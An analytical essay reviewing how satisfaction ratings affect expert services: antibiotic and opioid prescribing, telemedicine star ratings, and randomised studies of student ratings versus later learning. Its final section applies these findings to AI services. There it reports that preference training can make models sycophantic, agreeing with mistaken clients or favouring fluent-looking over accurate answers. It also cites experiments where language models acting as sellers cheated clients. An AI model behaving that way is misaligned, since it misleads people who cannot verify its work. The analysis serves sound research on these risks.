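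Telemedicine companies, whose doctors see patients by video, collect a star rating immediately after each visit. Kambam, Salehian and colleagues (2024), in *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice*, studied 47,695 rated visits by adults with a cold-like infection or bronchitis, excluding patients with another condition that might call for antibiotics. Patients gave five stars to 97.7 per cent of visits that ended with an antibiotic, 95.6 per cent of those that ended with another drug, such as a cough medicine or nasal spray, and 92.4 per cent of those that ended with no prescription.

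Kambam and colleagues question whether differences this small are meaningful. They probably don't matter to a patient choosing a doctor, but they could matter to a doctor whose employer ranks her against colleagues. Nearly all visits are rated five stars, so her rank depends on the few that aren't. The median doctor in the study had about 120 rated visits. Over that many visits, at these rates, a doctor who never prescribed anything would receive about nine ratings below five stars, and one who always prescribed antibiotics would receive about three.

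*Association Between Antibiotic Prescribing for Respiratory Tract Infections and Patient Satisfaction* (Martinez, Rood and colleagues, 2018), an earlier study, found a stronger link on another telemedicine platform. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 66 per cent of the 8,437 visits ended with an antibiotic. The telemedicine studies nearly provide the evidence that Anhang Price and colleagues had not found in 2015, although they use star ratings instead of CAHPS questions.

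All these studies compare patients whom doctors chose to treat with patients they chose not to treat, and the two groups may differ in other ways. Randomised trials avoid this problem, and several have tested delayed prescriptions, which patients are supposed to use only if they do not improve within a few days. *Systematic review of patient-oriented interventions to reduce unnecessary use of antibiotics* includes three trials of delayed against immediate antibiotics. Satisfaction with delayed and immediate prescriptions was 96 and 94 per cent in the first trial, 93 and 96 per cent in the second, and 77 and 91 per cent in the third. Only the last difference was statistically significant. A fourth trial compared four ways of delaying the prescription with giving no antibiotic, and satisfaction did not differ significantly among the groups.

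The evidence suggests that prescribing antibiotics raises ratings modestly, mostly among patients who wanted them. This effect can still add up across a whole practice. According to the review *Antibiotic use for acute respiratory tract infections (ARTI) in primary care*, patients were less satisfied in practices that prescribed few antibiotics.

### Opioids and patients' ratings

Studies that link opioids to higher scores have mostly compared individual patients or doctors. Donaldson, Heyming and colleagues (2021), in *A Multivariable Model of Parent Satisfaction, Pain, and Opioid Administration*, surveyed the parents of 15,895 children who had visited a children's hospital emergency department. Parents whose child got an opioid there were more likely to rate the department 9 or 10, after adjustment for pain, diagnosis and other factors. Milder painkillers were not associated with these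 high ratings.

The exception was teenagers in mild pain. The modelled chance of a top rating was 84 per cent for a 17-year-old who got an opioid for mild pain, compared with 92 per cent for one in severe pain. Donaldson and colleagues suggest that parents saw a needless risk of later misuse. If so, parents who had heard about the dangers of opioids could recognise at least one kind of overtreatment, and rated it lower.

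In *The Unintended Consequences of Linking Patient Satisfaction Scores to Physician Pay*, Berkovich describes an analysis he and Alison Leff did of doctors' practices in suburban Philadelphia. Doctors who prescribed more narcotics, benzodiazepines (a class of sedative) and stimulants had higher satisfaction scores. For stimulants, a prescription rate one percentage point higher was associated with a score 0.66 points higher. The link for antibiotics was positive but statistically weaker. Berkovich warns against reading these links as cause and effect, because patients tend to leave doctors who do not suit them, so a doctor who prescribes freely may gradually collect patients who like that.

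Lee, Hu and colleagues found no such link among surgical patients in Michigan in 2017. They sorted hospitals into fifths by the amount of opioids that patients obtained in the 30 days after discharge. AJMC's *HCAHPS pain scores not associated with opioid prescribing after surgery* reports that 69.5 per cent of patients in the lowest fifth and 69.1 per cent in the highest said their pain was always well controlled. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the survey asked about pain during the hospital stay, and patients obtained the opioids from pharmacies afterwards. The fifths were also fairly close together. HealthExec's *Prescribing more opioids won’t affect HCAHPS scores* gives cut-offs equivalent to about 47 oxycodone tablets of 5 milligrams for the lowest fifth and 62 for the highest.

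A change in hospital policy offers a more direct test. In October 2018, surgeons at NYU Langone Health in New York adopted a limit of 20 opioid tablets after hip arthroscopy, keyhole surgery on the hip joint. Bloom, Manjunath and colleagues (2021), in *Institutional Reductions in Opioid Prescribing Following Hip Arthroscopy*, compared 88 patients treated before the change with 25 treated after it. The average prescription fell by 56.5 per cent, from the equivalent of about 33 tablets to about 15. Patients' average rating of their pain control was 4.78 out of 5 before the change and 4.76 after.

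With only 25 patients in the later group, the study could have missed a small fall in satisfaction. It was large enough to detect a change of about 0.35 points, which is a lot on a scale where nearly everyone answers 4 or 5. Patients in both periods also took an anti-inflammatory painkiller for two weeks, so the new limit may have removed mainly tablets that they didn't need and were unlikely to miss. The result is reassuring for surgeons who overprescribe, but it doesn't show that doctors can halve opioids for every kind of pain without patients noticing.

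### Whether clinicians respond to the ratings

Many clinicians believe that ratings affect prescribing. Bloom and colleagues cite a survey of emergency physicians in which half thought patients were more satisfied when they got opioids, and about 30 per cent thought survey scores were higher as a result. Hospital doctors interviewed for *Clinical perspectives on hospitals' role in the opioid epidemic* named Medicare's payment rules among the influences on inappropriate opioid use. According to KFF Health News' *Doctors Wrestle With Mixed Messages When Deciding Whether To Prescribe Painkillers*, hospitals commonly base part of doctors' pay on patient ratings.

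The most detailed account comes from Kaiser Permanente Southern California, a health system that gives doctors a financial incentive for good scores. Munoz-Plaza, Parry and colleagues (2016), in *Integrating qualitative research methods into care improvement efforts*, interviewed nine of its doctors about sinusitis, for which guidelines usually advise against antibiotics in the first ten days. One said that a colleague who heavily overprescribed antibiotics probably had the best scores in the region. Another complained that a patient had reported her as mean after she rightly refused to prescribe an antibiotic, and that managers held the complaint against her.

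The nine doctors disagreed about how much the scores mattered, and they described other pressures that would exist without surveys. Some gave antibiotics against their judgment because an angry patient would otherwise keep visiting doctors until one agreed. One mentioned working people who had paid as much as 50 dollars, lost time at work, and resented going home with advice to rinse their sinuses. If these pressures are strong, abolishing the bonus would change less than its critics expect.

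Interviews and surveys show what clinicians believe about their own motives and their colleagues'. A better test would be to introduce a bonus for ratings in some clinics but not others and compare prescribing. None of the studies here did that. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts that the bonus would shift effort towards whatever patients notice, but the size of the shift would have to be measured.

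Ratings could also spread generous prescribing without any doctor changing her behaviour. Patients who want antibiotics or stimulants might gather around the doctors who prescribe them and rate those doctors highly, and employers might then give those doctors more patients or have them train new colleagues.

Paying doctors by their ratings can also reward things that have nothing to do with care. In Berkovich's analysis, women early in their careers scored 10.2 percentage points lower than men at the same stage on a commonly used measure. Tying pay to that score would cut these women's pay, and some of them might prescribe more to make up the difference.

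### The removal of the pain questions

Pain treatment is the clearest case of a government acting on this worry. In 2001 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, introduced standards for managing pain because hospitals often failed to assess or treat it. Many hospitals came to regard pain as a "fifth vital sign" alongside temperature and blood pressure. The hospital survey later included three questions about pain, as Pain News Network's *Medicare Pain Questions Being Dropped in 2017* reports. Patients were asked whether they had needed medicine for it, how often it was well controlled, and how often staff did everything they could to help. From 2012 the answers affected hospitals' payments.

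As overdose deaths rose, doctors' organisations and members of Congress pressed CMS to drop the pain questions. The American Hospital Association (2016) wanted Medicare to keep asking them and publishing the results, but to stop the scores affecting payment until the questions were redesigned. In November 2016 CMS removed the pain scores from the payment formula to eliminate "any financial pressure clinicians may feel to overprescribe". According to the American Society of Anesthesiologists' *CMS removes pain management questions from HCAHPS survey* (2016), the society had also warned that publishing the scores could have unintended consequences.

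CMS said at the same time that there was no empirical evidence of such an effect. It had already argued that patients' experience of pain did not dominate their overall assessment of a hospital, in a statement reproduced in Hays (2016), *Patient-Reported Outcomes (PROs) as Quality of Care Measures*. The agency acted as a precaution, because the mechanism was plausible and clinicians had complained strongly.

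On the replacement questions, patients reported how often staff talked with them about how much pain they had and how to treat it, according to the U.S. Pain Foundation. A patient could give the best answer even if a nurse had explained to her why she should not have more opioids. Some critics still expected the questions to create pressure to prescribe. Fierce Healthcare's *CMS proposes nixing pain-management questions from HCAHPS in response to opioid epidemic* reports that CMS then proposed to drop these questions too, out of an "abundance of caution". The form in use since January 2025 has no question about pain.

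No study seems to isolate the effect of these changes on prescribing, and one would be hard to design. Medicare changed the rules for all participating hospitals at once, which left no obvious comparison group. American opioid prescribing had also been falling since 2012. Bloom and colleagues list other measures from the same years, including Medicare restrictions in 2017 and a 2016 New York law that limited opioid prescriptions for acute pain to seven days. A fall in prescribing after the questions were removed would therefore be weak evidence that their removal caused it.

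Removing the pain questions also had a drawback. Hospitals had undertreated pain before anyone scored them on it, and patients know better than any doctor how much pain they felt. By the survey developers' standard, that made pain one of the subjects best suited to a patient survey.

### Whether the extra treatment does harm

The cough study gives good evidence that the extra antibiotic prescriptions brought little benefit. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 18 per cent of patients in Barcelona and 88 per cent in Bratislava, and earlier work on the same patients had found no association between these differences and recovery. In a trial published in 2013, Little and colleagues gave amoxicillin or a placebo to about 2,000 adults with chest infections but no suspected pneumonia. Symptoms lasted about as long in both groups. For every 30 patients who took amoxicillin, one fewer had new or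 worsening symptoms, and for every 21, one more had nausea, a rash or diarrhoea.

The harm to each patient is therefore small. The larger harm is resistance, the spread of bacteria that antibiotics no longer kill. Cziner and colleagues cite official estimates that the United States has more than 2.8 million resistant infections and at least 35,000 resulting deaths a year, and that about a third of outpatient antibiotic prescriptions may be unnecessary. Client ratings can't measure this harm because it falls on other people, often years later, and even a patient who understood her own case perfectly would have no reason to give a lower rating for it.

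Extra opioids can seriously harm patients. Bloom and colleagues cite a study in which more than a quarter of hip arthroscopy patients were still receiving opioid prescriptions over three months after the operation. They also attribute more than 46,000 American deaths in 2018 to the opioid epidemic, although illegally made opioids caused a large part of these. Nobody has worked out how many deaths, if any, began with doctors prescribing opioids to improve their scores, because the size of the effect of ratings on prescribing is unknown. The disputed findings on mortality among satisfied patients cannot provide that estimate, since those cohorts covered every kind of care.

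Other extra services mainly waste money, and some requests are justified. The actors with major depression got better care because they asked.

### Refusing a request and keeping the patient's goodwill

Defenders of patient surveys reply that a doctor can refuse a request and stay popular if she communicates well. Hays points out that Fenton and colleagues, who are among the critics, also wrote that doctors can keep patients satisfied without granting their requests if they address the patients' concerns. But they added that this takes longer visits and may be hard for many doctors.

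Randomised trials suggest that better communication can reduce antibiotic prescribing without making patients less satisfied. In a 2009 trial by Cals and colleagues, Dutch GPs learned to ask patients with chest infections about their worries, explain how long a cough normally lasts, and discuss the pros and cons of antibiotics. Trained GPs prescribed antibiotics to 27 per cent of these patients, and untrained GPs to 54 per cent. Patients in both groups recovered equally well and were about equally satisfied. In the same year, Francis and colleagues tested a booklet that British clinicians went through with the parents of children with respiratory infections. Clinicians who used it prescribed antibiotics to 20 per cent of the children, compared with 41 per cent for those who did not, and parents' satisfaction did not differ significantly.

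The trials of delayed prescriptions point the same way, apart from the one in which satisfaction fell from 91 to 77 per cent. They also suggest that granting patients' requests increases later demand. In one trial, 87 per cent of patients who got antibiotics at once believed the drugs work for their illness, compared with 60 per cent of those given a delayed prescription, and the delayed group was less inclined to consult again. Jerant, who worked on both of Fenton's mortality studies, found in 2017 that patients gave lower ratings to doctors who denied their requests. In *Denying patient requests lowers physician ratings* (Medical Xpress, 2017), he proposes watchful waiting as a middle way between refusing a request and granting it immediately.

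It is less clear whether communication works as well in short visits. All the doctors in Kambam and colleagues' telemedicine study had taken a course in explaining why antibiotics are unnecessary. They prescribed far fewer antibiotics and had higher ratings than doctors in earlier telemedicine studies, but those who prescribed nothing still got fewer five-star ratings than those who gave an antibiotic. Each extra minute of conversation raised the odds of five stars by 3 per cent. At that rate, a doctor would need roughly half an hour more to match the effect of an antibiotic, and the average visit took nine minutes. Prescribing a cough medicine or nasal spray instead closed more than half of the gap and took almost no extra time, which suggests that some patients want to leave with a treatment, whatever it is.

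Knowing the patient also helps a doctor refuse. A doctor at Kaiser told Munoz-Plaza and colleagues that she could talk a patient of many years out of a prescription even on a very busy day. Urgent-care and telemedicine doctors rarely know their patients that well. Explaining why a service is unnecessary also takes longer than ordering it, as a commentator told The Rheumatologist. A doctor whose employer tracks both her number of visits and her star ratings would therefore have reason to prescribe, even if she knew how to refuse well.

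## Teacher ratings checked against later learning

Teaching allows a cleaner test of ratings than medicine does. Researchers still dispute the link between patient satisfaction and mortality because satisfied patients may differ from dissatisfied ones in temperament or illness. Some colleges assign students to teachers at random, so one teacher's students are on average as able as another's. These colleges also require everyone to take a fixed sequence of courses. A student rates her mathematics teacher at the end of term, and months later she takes engineering courses that depend on the mathematics. Her grades in those courses are evidence about the teaching that she could not have had when she rated it, as in the economic example where a failure appears only after the client's rating.

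Nearly all North American colleges and universities use student ratings to evaluate their teachers, according to *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* (Uttl, White and Gonzalez, 2017). Students usually fill in the rating forms in the last few weeks of a course, and administrators consult the averages when they hire, promote or set pay.

### Calculus at the US Air Force Academy

Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used the records of 10,534 students who attended the US Air Force Academy between 2000 and 2007. The registrar there assigns students at random to sections of about 20, each taught by one professor, so they cannot choose their professors. They also take about 30 compulsory courses, so a humanities student who had a bad calculus professor must still take a second calculus course and six engineering courses.

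The researchers focused on introductory calculus, where professors could do little to raise their own students' marks. All sections followed the same syllabus and sat the same exam, and no professor set separate quizzes or assignments. Each professor marked one exam question for every student in the course.

Carrell and West estimated each professor's value added, meaning how much better or worse the professor's students did than their earlier test scores and other characteristics would predict. They estimated it separately for calculus and for the compulsory later courses that build on it. Students of a professor one standard deviation above average on either measure scored about 0.05 standard deviations higher in the corresponding courses.

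The researchers then compared professors' value added with their average ratings. The table shows the difference in value added, in standard deviations across professors, for each extra point in average rating.

| Rating question | Value added in calculus | Value added in later courses |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, well-organised instruction | 0.51 | −0.46 |
| Value of the questions and problems raised | 0.70 | −0.59 |
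| Knowledge of the material | 0.56 | −0.44 |
| The course as a whole | 0.49 | −0.39 |
| Amount the student learned | 0.59 | −0.47 |
| Effectiveness in helping the student learn | 0.54 | −0.45 |

Students of highly rated professors did better in calculus and worse in later courses, even when the rating was for how much students had learned. The professor who ranked last for students' results in later courses came sixth in the ratings and seventh for results in calculus. Students of professors with more than three years' experience did worse in calculus and better in later courses.

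Carrell and West could only speculate about the reason. Professors saw the exam in advance, so the less experienced ones may have taught to it while their colleagues covered the ideas more broadly. Students who did badly in calculus may also have worked harder afterwards to raise their grades, in which case their later success was not due to better teaching.

An extra rating point went with about half a standard deviation of value added, which amounts to only roughly 0.02 standard deviations in any one student's later grades.

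The negative sign is also less secure than the table suggests. For every question, the figure for later courses is close to the figure for calculus with the sign reversed, and the statistical model may produce some of this symmetry. The model allows for section effects, such as a group of students who happen to work well together, and estimates that these carry over almost completely into later courses. When a professor's students do well in both, it therefore attributes much of the result to the section. When they do well in calculus but only about average afterwards, it gives the professor a high score for calculus and a low one for later courses. Scores estimated this way tend to move in opposite directions even if professors' true effects on calculus and on later courses are unrelated. The model's direct estimate of the relationship between these effects implies a correlation of only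 about −0.15, not statistically distinguishable from zero, while the correlation between professors' rankings on the two scores is −0.68. The study is good evidence that ratings did not reward lasting learning, but weaker evidence that they penalised it.

### Compulsory courses at Bocconi University

*Evaluating students' evaluations of professors* (Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari, 2011; journal version 2014) found the same negative link with a different method. The study followed 1,206 students who entered Bocconi University in Milan in 1998. The university randomly assigned students to a class for each compulsory course, and all classes in a course had the same syllabus and exam. The researchers measured teaching effectiveness in 230 classes by students' grades in later compulsory courses, adjusting for class size, the mix of students, lecture times and the teachers' age, rank and research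 record.

The average difference in students' later grades between the best and worst teacher of a course was 0.23 standard deviations, or about 3 per cent of the average grade. Some of this gap must be chance, since some classes do unusually well whoever teaches them. Braga and colleagues used the usual relationship between grades and pay to estimate that the gap was worth about 14 euros a month in a graduate's first job.

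Students rated their teachers near the end of term, before the exam. Teachers whose students did better in later courses got lower ratings for overall quality, clarity and the ability to interest students, while those whose students got higher grades in the same course got higher ratings. The link with same-course grades may partly reflect generous marking, because Bocconi teachers usually marked their own students' papers. The link with later results is more informative because other teachers taught and marked those courses.

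Braga and colleagues calculated that a one-standard-deviation increase in effectiveness lowered a teacher's rating for overall quality by about half a standard deviation, enough to move a teacher from the middle of the rankings to the 31st percentile. But they also found that effectiveness accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in ratings that remained after the adjustments, which suggests a much weaker link. A link as strong as they calculated would normally account for about a quarter of that variation. The evidence that the link is negative is stronger than the evidence for its size. The link remained negative when the researchers excluded courses in which students seemed to have switched to popular teachers' classes. The measure of effectiveness also hardly changed when they allowed for students' earlier grades, which makes it less likely that students were just catching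 up after a bad teacher.

The link was weaker in the quarter of classes with the largest share of students who had excelled in the admission test, where the coefficient was −0.14, compared with −0.50 in all classes. A radio report by WUTC (2014) claimed that classes full of highly skilled students give highly skilled teachers high marks, but the 2011 figures show only a weaker negative link. They also come from just 56 classes, and the link did not weaken gradually as the share of strong students rose.

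### Ratings and exam results in the same course

At both colleges, higher ratings went with better results in the course that students were rating. Older multisection studies test this link in many more places. In these studies, several teachers teach sections of one course with a common exam, and researchers compare each section's average rating with its average exam result. In 1981, Cohen combined 68 such studies and found an average correlation of 0.43, which defenders of ratings cited for decades as proof that students learn more from highly rated teachers.

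Uttl and colleagues attribute most of this correlation to small studies. In a study of five sections, only a correlation above about 0.88 is statistically significant, and journals prefer to publish significant results. Two psychology studies from 1953, with five sections each, found correlations of 0.89 and −0.80. When Uttl and colleagues corrected Cohen's data for this bias, the correlation fell to 0.27. In Feldman's 1989 meta-analysis, learning correlated most strongly with how well teachers prepared and organised their courses, but the same correction lowered that correlation from 0.57 to 0.05. Uttl and colleagues' own meta-analysis, which included newer studies, found no significant correlation between ratings and learning.

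The phrase "not related" in the title of Uttl and colleagues' paper is a little too strong. A 2012 study by Beleche and colleagues, with 82 sections, found a correlation of 0.21, just short of statistical significance by a simple test. A 1956 study of 89 sections found 0.19, but Uttl and colleagues left it out because the students were in military training. A correlation of 0.2 is not zero, but it is too weak for ranking individual teachers, since ratings would account for only about 4 per cent of the differences in exam results. The studies' results also varied by more than chance would explain, so ratings may track learning in some courses and not in others.

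Defenders of student ratings argue that students are uniquely placed to judge teaching because they sit through all of it. Uttl and colleagues reply that students must also be able to judge how much they have learned, and that the weakest students are the worst at this. They cite experiments by Kruger and Dunning in which Cornell students whose work earned Ds and Fs thought it deserved at least a B. Uttl and colleagues do not object to teachers using ratings as feedback on their own courses.

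Inside Higher Ed reported the meta-analysis as another reason to question ratings. It also cited a Stanford investigation that called many meta-analyses misleading, a warning that applies to the new meta-analysis as well as the earlier ones.

### Whether students misjudge good teaching or dislike the work

Students might give a good teacher a low rating because they cannot tell that he is good, or because he makes them work. Braga and colleagues modeled the second reason. In their model, a teacher spends a share *m* of the course on real teaching and the rest on drilling for the exam. A student's grade is *m* × *h*(*e*) + (1 − *m*) × *d*, where *e* is her effort, *h*(*e*) is the grade she would get from real teaching with that effort, and *d* is the grade every student would get from drilling. Her satisfaction is her grade minus a penalty for effort, *e*² / 2*a*, where *a* is her ability.

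Suppose, using simple numbers that are not from the paper, that drilling gives every student a 4 out of 10 and that under real teaching a student's grade equals her effort. Under real teaching, a student with an ability of 10 is most satisfied when she makes an effort of 10. She gets a 10, but the effort takes 5 points off her satisfaction, leaving 5, so she prefers the real teacher. A student with an ability of 6 is most satisfied under real teaching when she makes an effort of 6. She gets a 6, but the effort takes off 3 points, leaving 3. Her satisfaction under drilling is 4, so she prefers the driller, although the real teacher would have given her a higher grade.

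In this model, both students know which kind of teacher they have, and they rate him by how they fared rather than by what he taught them. To support this assumption, Braga and colleagues looked up the weather on the days when students filled in the forms. Ratings of overall quality were about 0.9 points lower on rainy days, on a scale of 0 to 10, although the students were rating the whole course. But ratings were higher on foggy days, which is hard to explain by mood, so chance may have produced some of these results.

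The best evidence that students also misjudge their learning comes from an experiment in physics classes. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared conventional lectures with active instruction, in which students work on problems during class. According to Meristem's *Actively engaged students don't realise how much they're learning*, a summary for teachers, every student took one class of each kind. They scored higher on a test of learning after the active class but thought they had learned more from the lecture. Because the same students judged both methods, differences in temperament between students cannot explain the result.

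Some students called the active class "disjointed" and worried nobody would correct their mistakes, according to interviews in The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning*. The researchers believe students took the extra mental effort as a sign that they were learning badly. *Are students learning as much as they think they are?*, by Deslauriers and McCarty, argues that colleges should adopt methods proven to work, just as patients want a treatment that cures them, not one that only makes them feel cured. However, the experiment measured how much students felt they had learned from single classes, and that feeling may not affect how they rate a teacher after a whole term. Deslauriers and colleagues expect students to see the value of active work as a course goes on.

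Other studies suggest that the misjudgement is common but not universal. In *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5 per cent of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77 per cent in lecture-based classes, though students were not randomly assigned to the classes. Allen and Baughman (2016) randomised tutorial groups in *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*. The 39 students who answered their questionnaire knew more after the active version but did not rate it higher.

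In a later randomised trial, *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, students felt that they learned more in the active sessions, enjoyed them more and thought the instructor more effective. The researchers suggest that medical students, who already have a degree, may be better at judging their own learning. But students with better academic records did not respond differently from the others, which is some evidence against the idea that stronger students judge their learning better.

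### What later grades leave out

Random assignment shows that the teachers caused the differences in later grades, but not why students rated some teachers higher or whether any teachers changed their methods to please students. Neither the Air Force study nor the Bocconi study compared teachers who had more to gain from good ratings with those who had less, so neither measures what happens when an employer starts to reward good ratings.

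Later exams are also an incomplete measure of teaching. A popular teacher may persuade students to continue with a subject, and Carrell and West cite a 2009 study by Hoffmann and Oreopoulos that linked professors' ratings to whether students dropped a course and whether they took more courses in the same subject. Making every later course compulsory keeps the comparison fair, but it also hides this possible benefit.

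Teaching differs from most expert services, such as car repair, because the client does much of the work. The Bocconi explanation probably applies best to services that are effective partly because they demand effort from the client, such as physiotherapy or language lessons. Grades can show that students learned too little, but not that a course was longer or more expensive than they needed, so these studies don't measure any equivalent of overtreatment.

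### Asking students later

Braga and colleagues suggest collecting ratings after students have had time to use what they learned. This should help if students misjudge their learning at first, and it might also help if they only dislike the work, since the effort will be over. They also propose giving more weight to the best students' ratings, which would require the administration to know who wrote each one.

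Teachers can also please students with generous grades. Teachers of Bocconi's core statistics course commonly swapped papers at random before marking them, and in the only year when they did not, average grades rose substantially. Collecting ratings later could make this problem worse, because students would know their grades by then and some might punish a teacher who had marked them strictly. They would also remember the teaching less well.

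## What the precedents predict for AI services, and where the comparison is weak

Some researchers have already compared AI systems with mechanics and doctors. Biermann, Horton and Walter, in *Algorithmic advice as a credence good*, gave 1,263 people an algorithm's advice on an estimation task and found that participants could not verify its quality. Zhang, Li and Bao (2026), in *AI as a Credence Good*, an economics preprint that has not been peer reviewed, modelled competition between AI companies whose clients have the same difficulty. The evidence on human experts suggests five more specific predictions about AI services that clients judge by their own satisfaction. These are inferences from repairs, medicine and teaching, except where a named work makes the same argument. In an AI service, the client is also the principal, the person or body the system acts for.

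### The developer and the model

A mechanic both chooses the repair and keeps the profit, but in an AI service the developer earns the revenue and the model produces the answers. The motive to exploit clients therefore lies with the developer, while rewarded approval acts on the model.

The idea of exploitation applies to the developer, which usually knows more than its clients about how often its system makes mistakes. In Zhang and colleagues' model, two companies each choose between a reliable system and a cheaper, faster one. Suppose that reliability saves each client errors worth 10, slower answers are worth 2 less to her, and the company pays 3 more to serve her. The reliable system then creates 5 more in value per client. But if only 30 per cent of clients can understand the evidence of reliability, clients on average value the reliable system just 1 more than the other (30 per cent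 of 10, minus 2). That doesn't cover the extra 3, so neither company gains by offering it, even though nobody has lied and any certificate of reliability would be accurate.

Developers can also overcharge. Many bill by the token, a short piece of text. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) treats this kind of billing as a credence good and argues that smaller providers have less reputation to lose by cheating. Overtreatment can mean longer use. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that usage-based prices and user-retention targets reward continued conversation even when the client would be better off with less of it. For the same reason, the questions for AI companies in Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* include whether executives' pay depends on user growth.

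The closest precedent for a model trained by rewarding approval is the garage owner who sincerely distrusts gaskets and whose customers are delighted with their new coolers. A model instructed to earn money as a seller is an exception, closer to the ordinary mechanic. When Erlei and Meub put language models in that position, most cheated unless the instructions told them to care about the client's gains too.

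Because of this split, one remedy will rarely cover both problems. Honest billing would not change what a model's training rewarded, and a developer could still miscount tokens even with better ratings.

### Effort moves to what the client can see

The precedent is Holmstrom and Milgrom's worker, who neglects the tasks that his bonus does not cover. An AI model has no working day to divide between tasks, but preference training can have a similar effect, because a judge who can assess only fluency may prefer a fluent answer to a more accurate one. Tone, layout, speed and apparent confidence should therefore improve faster than accuracy on points that clients cannot check. Zhang and colleagues expect the same bias in markets, because users can observe price, speed and design but often not reliability.

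In episode 33 of the podcast AXRP (2024), the researcher Scott Emmons gives a formal version of the problem in preference training, which maximises how good the outcome looks to the person judging it. He calls one possible result inflation, where the person overestimates the outcome more than she would with the best possible system.

The visible and hidden qualities of a service do not always compete. A doctor who listens well can diagnose better as a result, and an AI system that sets out a calculation step by step is easier to follow and may also make fewer mistakes. The prediction holds only where a good impression is easier to produce than a good answer.

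### The direction of error depends on what shows

The expert paid only by ratings did not get lower ratings for overtreating clients, or for undertreating them if the failure showed late. An AI service could make both mistakes. Someone who asks about a mild headache may get a long list of possible causes and advice to have several tests, and may take the length as a sign of care. Someone who asks for a summary of her lease may be pleased with one that leaves out the clause on repairs, and discover the omission when the boiler breaks.

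So AI services are likely to do too much where extra work looks thorough, and too little where failures show up late. The teaching studies are the best precedent for doing too little, since teachers did not get higher end-of-term ratings for teaching things students could still use a year later.

*RLHS* (2025) makes a similar argument about preference training, using the example of a shopper who likes optimistic advice at first and later regrets the purchase. It proposes collecting feedback once the consequences are visible, much as Braga and colleagues proposed for student ratings. This would help in the lease example but not in the headache example, because a client who had unnecessary tests and feels well has no reason to lower her rating, even later.

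### Agreement pays best with clients who are already sure

Among urgent-care patients, antibiotics were associated with higher satisfaction only when patients had expected to need them, and most of all when they strongly expected it. The equivalent for an AI system is a client who states a belief or a plan and wants to hear that it is sound. If a client has no prior view, the system can give a correct answer without losing goodwill. A client who is certain of a mistaken view most needs a correction and is also the most likely to rate the system poorly for it.

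*SycoEval-EM* (2026), a study of simulated emergency consultations, raises this concern about medicine, that training for user satisfaction may favour breaking treatment guidelines when patients want something the evidence does not support. There is some support for the prediction in the data developers train on. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found that the preference for agreeable answers was stronger where users showed little openness to disagreement.

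A person who makes a firm request may be right, as with the actors who described major depression. For instance, a client may be right to insist that an AI system has misread her contract. How often a system gives way to its clients is therefore a poor measure of quality unless the researcher also knows who was right.

### Ratings can be right on average and mislead under pressure

Ratings still reflect what clients do observe, which may be why they were some guide to the quality of Berlin's repair shops and of hospitals. A highly rated AI system is likewise probably better than a poorly rated one in many respects. Ratings become a less reliable guide when a developer selects strongly for high ratings.

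Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse why. One method they consider generates several draft answers, scores each with the reward model and shows the client the highest-scoring one. Suppose a client has a false belief, and half of a system's drafts correct her while half agree with her. Every correction scores 1. Nine in ten agreeing drafts score 0, but the tenth is so charming that it scores 5. The honest drafts still score higher on average, because the agreeing drafts average only 0.5.

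With two drafts to choose from, the client sees an agreeing answer 30 per cent of the time, down from 50 per cent without any selection. With fifty drafts, she sees one 92 per cent of the time, because at least one of the fifty is usually the charming kind. The scores are the same in both cases and only the pressure has changed. Shapira and colleagues prove that training on the scores can reverse in the same way, as rare answers with very high scores come to outweigh the average. (The figures here are invented; real reward models may have no such charming tail.)

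This warning is more precise than any the evidence on doctors and teachers could support, because nobody has put a clinic under fifty times its usual pressure to please patients. It also means that a rating that passes a check at one level of pressure may still be a poor guide at a higher one.

### Reputation corrects little

A reputation built from clients' ratings cannot reflect errors the clients did not see. In the laboratory market without rules, letting clients recognise experts did little to reduce undertreatment, whereas liability prevented it. Similarly, millions of five-star reviews should make an AI service little safer on the points its reviewers could not judge, and checks that do not depend on clients' opinions should protect clients more.

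Reputation can even discourage experts from improving their diagnoses. Erlei and Meub (2024), in *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets*, let human experts pay for an algorithm that raised their diagnostic accuracy to 90 per cent. When clients could recognise experts from round to round, the more able experts, who were right only 75 per cent of the time without the algorithm, were less likely to buy it than the less able ones. Erlei and Meub attribute this to experts signalling their skill by doing without the algorithm.

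In the later version of their study, *Advised by an Algorithm*, Biermann, Horton and Walter (2025) asked people to estimate the number of dots in a picture with help from an algorithm that guessed far too low. Explaining how the algorithm worked made people rely on it less but did not improve their estimates. Their estimates did improve when they got information from outside the service, in this case the correct number after each round. Most clients of an AI service never learn the correct answer, so someone else would have to check the service's work.

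Zhang and colleagues compare certification, minimum standards and liability. Certification helps only as far as clients understand it. Minimum standards remove the worst systems, but also cheap ones that would be good enough for trivial tasks. Liability makes errors expensive for the developer regardless of what clients understand.

Liability does not rule out overtreatment, however, and there are signs of a bias towards it in AI advice. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, studied a chatbot for hospital patients that recommended tests without reservation in 94.5 per cent of mentions, but antibiotics in only 7.8 per cent. In their explanation, developers fear blame for a harmful drug, while patients and the health system pay for an unnecessary test. Caution about drugs may also protect patients, so the pattern cannot be attributed to self-interest alone.

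### Where the comparison is weak

A dentist earns more by treating a healthy tooth, but a model earns nothing from its recommendations, so the model itself lacks the motive behind most of the cheating in the credence goods literature. Its advice can still be biased. Chen and colleagues' chatbot was free to patients and had no drugs or tests to sell, yet its advice favored one direction. Rewards for approval can also influence a model that earns no fee, just as they can influence a salaried teacher.

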